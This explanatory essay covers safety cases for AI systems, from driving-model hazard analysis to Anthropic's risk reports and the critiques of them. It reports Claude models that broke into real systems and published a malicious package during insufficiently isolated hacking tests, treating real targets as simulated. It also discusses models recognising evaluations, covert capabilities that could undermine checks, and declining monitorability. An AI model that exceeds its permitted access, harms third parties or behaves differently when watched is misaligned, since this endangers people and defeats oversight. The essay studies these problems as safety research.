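1. They listed five functions that SimLingo should perform: process camera information, reach the destination, comment on the driving situation, align its actions with the instructions, and reject dangerous instructions.
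2. They combined these with nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and changing lanes, and asked what would happen if a function failed. They rated each resulting hazard by its severity, its likelihood and how well someone could control it.
3. They extended the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the system accepts a harmless instruction.
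4. They filled in the patterns for each situation and looked for evidence in SimLingo's documents and outputs.

The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. The context limits this claim to the CARLA driving simulator, with a camera as the sensor and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The case includes a claim about accepting safe instructions partly because one measure of success in the simulator is whether the car reaches its destination without accruing too many penalty points. A case for a real road would need a different justification for including that claim.

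Dividing the argument by driving situation partly makes up for not dividing it by component. A reviewer can ask whether the car rejects dangerous instructions while overtaking without knowing which part of the model makes the decision. But whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the traffic. Suppose a passenger says "overtake" when the car is travelling at 80 kilometres per hour, the manoeuvre takes 8 seconds, and an oncoming truck is travelling at the same speed. The two vehicles approach each other by about 356 metres in that time. The instruction is dangerous if the truck is 300 metres away and may be safe if it is 600 metres away, so the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions depends on how well the model judges distance from the camera image.

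SimLingo's comments on its driving can't settle this, because the same model produces both the comments and the commands. An error that leads it to overtake when it shouldn't may also lead it to comment that "the road ahead is clear". Radar with its own link to the brakes would be a more independent check, but only for the hazards it can detect.

The study shows that engineers can write a structured argument for this kind of system, but it does not establish how often SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately hostile instructions to future work, and they also plan to try the method on other driving models.

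### What the top claim should be

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants regulators to rely on the first standard for now. Its best argument is that nobody has defined the human driver precisely enough to compare a car with one. NHTSA acknowledged in 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards did not yet exist.

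The carmakers also object to a provision in the draft that an automated car's driving must not cause collisions, pointing out that some collisions are unavoidable. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour needs 5.8 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it would hit somebody who stepped out from behind a van 5 metres ahead. A standard of "no unreasonable risk" allows for such a crash, but a reviewer can still ask whether the car should have slowed down beside the van.

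This standard is weak because it doesn't quantify "unreasonable" either. Consumer Reports notes that American regulators determine what is unreasonable mainly by investigating defects, usually after people have started using the vehicle. Until then, the company decides for itself. A claim based on comparison with human drivers is easier to disprove, because anyone with the crash counts and mileage can calculate whether the cars are doing worse. Consumer Reports considers the comparison a sound basis but wants objective criteria for it.

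Whether a driverless car is safer than human drivers depends on which drivers the company compares it with. If, for example, human drivers average 4 injury crashes per million miles, and one of the four happens because a driver is drunk, tired or looking at a phone, a careful driver would have roughly 3. A driverless car with 3.5 would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. Crash statistics like those Waymo used measure the average driver, whereas the UN rules refer to a careful one.

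Proposed UN guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept and asks each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept, taking account of national differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer could use a reference driver model, a behaviour-based standard, or both, and no approach is preferred in advance. This flexibility suits different designs but makes manufacturers' claims harder to compare.

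An average can also hide increased harm to some groups. If human drivers would injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and a driverless fleet injures 30 of each over the same distance, total injuries fall by 40% but pedestrian injuries rise by half. The claim "safer than human drivers" would be true, but a pedestrian could reasonably object to it. The public may also expect driverless vehicles to be more than just as safe as human drivers. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones.

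"No unreasonable risk" is therefore the better top claim, with the comparison as one of several claims beneath it. A fleet might have very few crashes and still regularly drive past stopped school buses. It would pass on the comparison alone, but a reviewer could call the risk unreasonable because the company knows about the fault and can fix it. The top claim is testable only if the company sets limits before it sees the results, such as a maximum injury rate for pedestrians and a list of faults that would take the cars off the road.

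## Cases for general-purpose models and agents

A carmaker can set a limit on pedestrian injuries because a car's purpose is known, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed use. The same model can summarise a contract or, as an agent that uses software tools by itself, run commands on a company's servers.

Hazard analysis normally starts from a system's function. The depot robot carries parcels, so engineers ask what happens if it goes too far, too fast or not at all. They can't do this for a general-purpose model because nobody wrote down its functions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train such a model on a simple objective, like predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what it can do. Some abilities appear only with particular prompts, or after somebody connects the model to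 new tools.

The operating domain is also open, because users can type anything in any language and companies can connect the model to systems that its developers never tested it with. Tests of how a model answers questions are weak evidence of how it will behave with access to a payroll system.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered models as of 15 July. By 9 September, Anthropic was comparing Claude Mythos 5, one of the report's two main models, with two newer ones. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. A company that rents a model has even less control because, as Lee and colleagues note, the supplier may change it without notice.

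### One case for the application, another for the model

One response to the lack of a fixed function is to write the case for a single application built on the model, such as a program that sorts complaint letters for a city council. Because developers know the application's users, inputs and permissions, they can list hazards in the usual way and guard the model with conventional software. If the program cannot send money or delete records, the case needs no claim about whether the model would try to.

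A case for the model itself has to hold for many applications, including some that nobody has built yet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed such cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, as a tool for both companies and regulators. Researchers have since sketched several kinds of argument. An inability argument claims that the model cannot perform a dangerous task even with testers' help. A control argument claims that safeguards would stop the model if it attempted the task. An alignment argument claims that the model will not perform the task even though it is able to.

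Inability is the easiest of these to test, but the argument fails once a model becomes capable enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives an example of an alignment argument. Developers would train a model through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The case rests on four claims:

1. The model has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game implies that the model is mostly honest.
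3. The model will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The setting in which people use it can tolerate some errors.

Developers can test the first claim with debate scores. The second is a scientific hypothesis, and higher scores don't support it, because a model might win debates by being persuasive. The sketch treats the missing support as open research problems. The fourth claim concerns the setting, so even a case for a model depends partly on where people use the model.

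The council could cite the developer's case in its own, but only for the claims that case covers. An argument that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe does not show that the model sorts letters written in Polish as accurately as those written in English.

### Reusable templates

Lee and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency and the University of Ottawa, published a set of templates for both kinds of case in January 2026. They observe that developers use terms inconsistently, so one team's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different from another's. Their templates sort the parts of a case as follows:

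| Part | Types |
|---|---|
| Claims | Assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based |
| Arguments | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative |
| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, field data, model-based |

The types can overlap. Four patterns combine them to deal with recurring problems: finding out what a model can do, judging risk when there are no known right answers, managing updates, and accepting risk against a threshold.

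Lee and colleagues apply their approach to a government system that evaluates tenders. An example with invented details shows how the pattern for judging risk without right answers could work. A language model scores the quality of bids for a city agency's cleaning contracts, and a panel of officials sees the scores and picks a winner. Nobody knows which bid deserved to win, so the agency can't measure the system's accuracy, but it can compare the system with the existing process, in which two panels sometimes disagree. The claim is that a panel with the scores disagrees with a panel without them at most 5 percentage points more often than two panels without the scores disagree with each other.

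1. The agency's director sets the 5-point margin before anyone runs a test.
2. Two ordinary panels separately judge 200 past tenders. They pick different winners in 30, or 15%.
3. For another 200 tenders, a panel with the system and an ordinary panel pick different winners in 26, or 13%.
4. The difference is −2 points. Its standard error is √(0.13 × 0.87/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200), or about 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −8.8 to +4.8 points.

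The upper end is just inside the margin, so the claim passes. With a margin of 3 points, it would have failed on the same data.

This comparison can't reveal a prejudice that the officials and the model share. If both favour polished bids from large firms, they will agree with each other and the results will look good. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody formally certified the human or automated systems that serve as baselines in such comparisons. The agency therefore needs further claims, which the templates could classify like this:

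| Claim | Type of claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bidder's name and size do not affect its score | Assertion-based | Causal | 500 bids scored twice, with only the name and size changed |
| The system cannot see prices or award a contract | Constraint-based | Demonstrative | An inspection of its access rights, and attempts to exceed them |
| The system notices a missing insurance certificate at least 99 times in 100 | Capability-based | Demonstrative | 300 bids without a certificate, all of them noticed |
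| It is fair to use the system because losing bidders can ask for a human review | Assertion-based | Normative | Legal advice, records of past reviews |

The claim about access rights doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so those rights also limit the damage if a bidder hides instructions to the model in a bid.

Suppose the supplier replaces the model in June. The claim about access rights still holds, but the agency has to repeat the comparison, the paired scoring and the certificate test. Officials score bids by hand in the meantime. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the agency won't know to repeat the tests. It could ask for a contract that fixes the version, or have the model score the same 20 reference bids every morning and investigate any unusual change.

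The templates help authors notice missing kinds of argument or evidence, but they can't show whether 5 points is a fair margin. The agency's director would have to defend that margin to a losing bidder.

### Anthropic's published cases

Anthropic has published partial cases for its models since October 2025. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models then in use posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In 2026 the company published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a broader report in February, an *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the August report.

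The August report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about misalignment is the most formal. It addresses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

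The argument divides misalignment into three kinds. For each, the risk is roughly

chance that the misalignment exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance that the safeguards fail.

| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic considers the risk low |
|---|---|
| Known | The expected harm is low (Claim 2), and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, in most situations | It is very unlikely to exist (Claim 3), and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 6) |
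| Unknown, in particular situations | The expected harm is low (Claim 4), and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5) |

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's checks. Much of the case depends on this claim, because Anthropic repeatedly reasons that serious misalignment would have left signs and that it has seen none. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

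This dependence affects the overall risk estimate. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance of misalignment in most situations and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it, so the chance of both is 0.2%. If Claim 1 is false, suppose the figures are 10% and 80%, so the chance of both is 8%. An assessor who is 95% sure of Claim 1 should then estimate the chance at 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 8%, or 0.59%. This is about three times the estimate that assumes Claim 1 is true, and two-thirds of it comes from the 5% doubt about that claim. More evidence about Claim 1 would therefore help more than more evidence about the safeguards.

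METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. For the pilot, it saw redacted and unredacted drafts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that the evidence was generally represented clearly but wanted more analysis in some places. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low but was concerned that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the alignment assessment.

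METR had less access for the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can find a missing step in its argument, but they can't discover that a test result is wrong. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expect different terms in future.

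*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, highlights another part of the August report, which describes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Claim 5 relies partly on monitoring, so a gap like this weakens it. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may reveal errors in the reasoning but is poor evidence for Claim 1, since the case is partly about whether Claude can be trusted.

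### Tests that were not isolated

Tests of dangerous abilities rely on the assumption that the test itself can't hurt anybody. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which this assumption was false. Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target in hacking exercises. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it.

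One outside partner had built all four exercises. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth turned up later among transcripts the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million for closer review, and found no further cases as severe.

The incidents directly undercut the claim that the test environment had no route to the internet. This is an ordinary engineering claim, like the claim that only a person with a key can restore power to the depot robot. Testers could have checked it at the start of each run by trying to reach an outside address.

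The incidents also undercut a claim about the models. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

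That admission weakens any claim that a model is safe because the audits found nothing serious. It also affects Claim 2 of the August report, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Less than a month after publishing that claim, Anthropic wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failures could be. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so Claim 2 may still be true, but Anthropic should reassess it.

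In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, Mythos 5 agents acted against real people in a small number of runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet controls and added monitoring during the tests. When AISI researchers recreated the incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real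 people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in models from other companies. It advises testers to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

### Tests that the model recognises

Even a perfectly isolated test can mislead, because the model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This weakens the claim that a model behaves in use as it does in tests, and every argument based on an audit that found no problems depends on that claim.

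Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent test scenarios without misbehaving. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehaviour in such scenarios is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model behaved well in 960 of them only because it suspected a test, then just the other 40 are informative, and the upper bound rises to about 7%.

A model can note that it may be in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance and argues that Anthropic has not shown how close its models come to it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the company gives little or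 no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

A model that suspects a test might behave more carefully, which would make it look too safe in audits, or more recklessly, because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. Testers could estimate the effect by running each scenario twice, once with the clues that give away a test and once without. If a model misbehaved in 2 of 400 runs with the clues and 14 of 400 without them, the ordinary audit would understate the rate of misbehavior by a factor of seven.

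Frequent suspicion of being tested would matter less if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary work, because tests and use would then be alike in this respect. But a model that often mistakes real work for a test could repeat the dangerous error that models made in the hacking exercises, when they treated real companies as simulated targets.

Monitoring during use can make up for some of this uncertainty, but it is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the AISI article, finds that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A developer therefore can't simply rely less on Claim 3 and more on Claim 5.

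### Two opposite objections

In March 2026, Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York argued that safety cases for frontier models use the name of an established practice but neglect most of its methods. They say developers usually wait until the end to build the argument, after they have trained and tested a model, and then call it safe to release because they found nothing wrong. In aerospace, according to them, a system is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the danger, and tests are only one part of the argument.

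They also find errors in how people write these cases. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. Most broadly, they argue that although supporters recommend safety cases for AI because other industries have used them successfully, that record is irrelevant if AI developers don't adopt the methods behind it.

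As a remedy, Feakins and colleagues propose basing the case on a risk assessment that starts before training and continues until the developer retires the model. The developer identifies hazards, assesses and controls the risk from each, sets an acceptable level of risk, and records the decisions. Their two example hazards are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For the weapons hazard, a developer could change what the model learns in training as well as test the finished model. Before building a new type of model, managers could also consider whether it would hide the reasoning that monitors read.

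Part of this criticism no longer applies to Anthropic. Its April update covers how the company monitored training, and one branch of Claim 3 in the August report argues that training probably didn't produce a dangerous model. But Feakins and colleagues also want to see what the developer changed, and when, to make a dangerous model less likely.

Long (2026), a doctoral student who works among York's safety researchers, raises the opposite objection. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long argues that anyone who applies these methods to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and their goals are. If Long is right, telling developers to follow established practice is of little use, because nobody knows how to follow it for such a system.

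Long explains that safety assurance begins by drawing a system boundary around what the designer is responsible for. If the boundary is too small, some risks never get addressed, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things nobody controls. The boundary is easy to draw for the depot robot, but an agent may write new programs, hand work to copies of itself and leave notes that later copies read, and it isn't clear which of these belong inside. Engineers also usually concentrate on harm from intended use and leave deliberate attacks to others. A misaligned model doesn't fit this division, because it could work against its operators while they use it as intended.

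The hacking exercises test both objections. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned, and checking a network connection requires no theory of agency. The York critique is right on this point, because a hazard analysis of the exercises should have covered what would happen if the isolation failed. But the difficulty of explaining and predicting the model's behavior supports Long. Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did and could not identify a single root cause. It also says that building tests that show how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. A developer can list "the model treats real systems as simulated" as a hazard, but nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate how likely that is or to show that a change in training has fixed it.

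Long's objection is much weaker for an application like the tender system. The system has a clear boundary, and its most important limits hold whatever the model's goals are. For the model itself, a developer can do the engineering that is already possible, mark the claim about the model's goals as unsupported, and restrict the model's access until somebody can support the claim. A developer loses little by restricting a model that only reads bids, but far more by restricting one that does much of the company's research. The developers with the most capable agents therefore have the strongest incentive to accept the claim too early.
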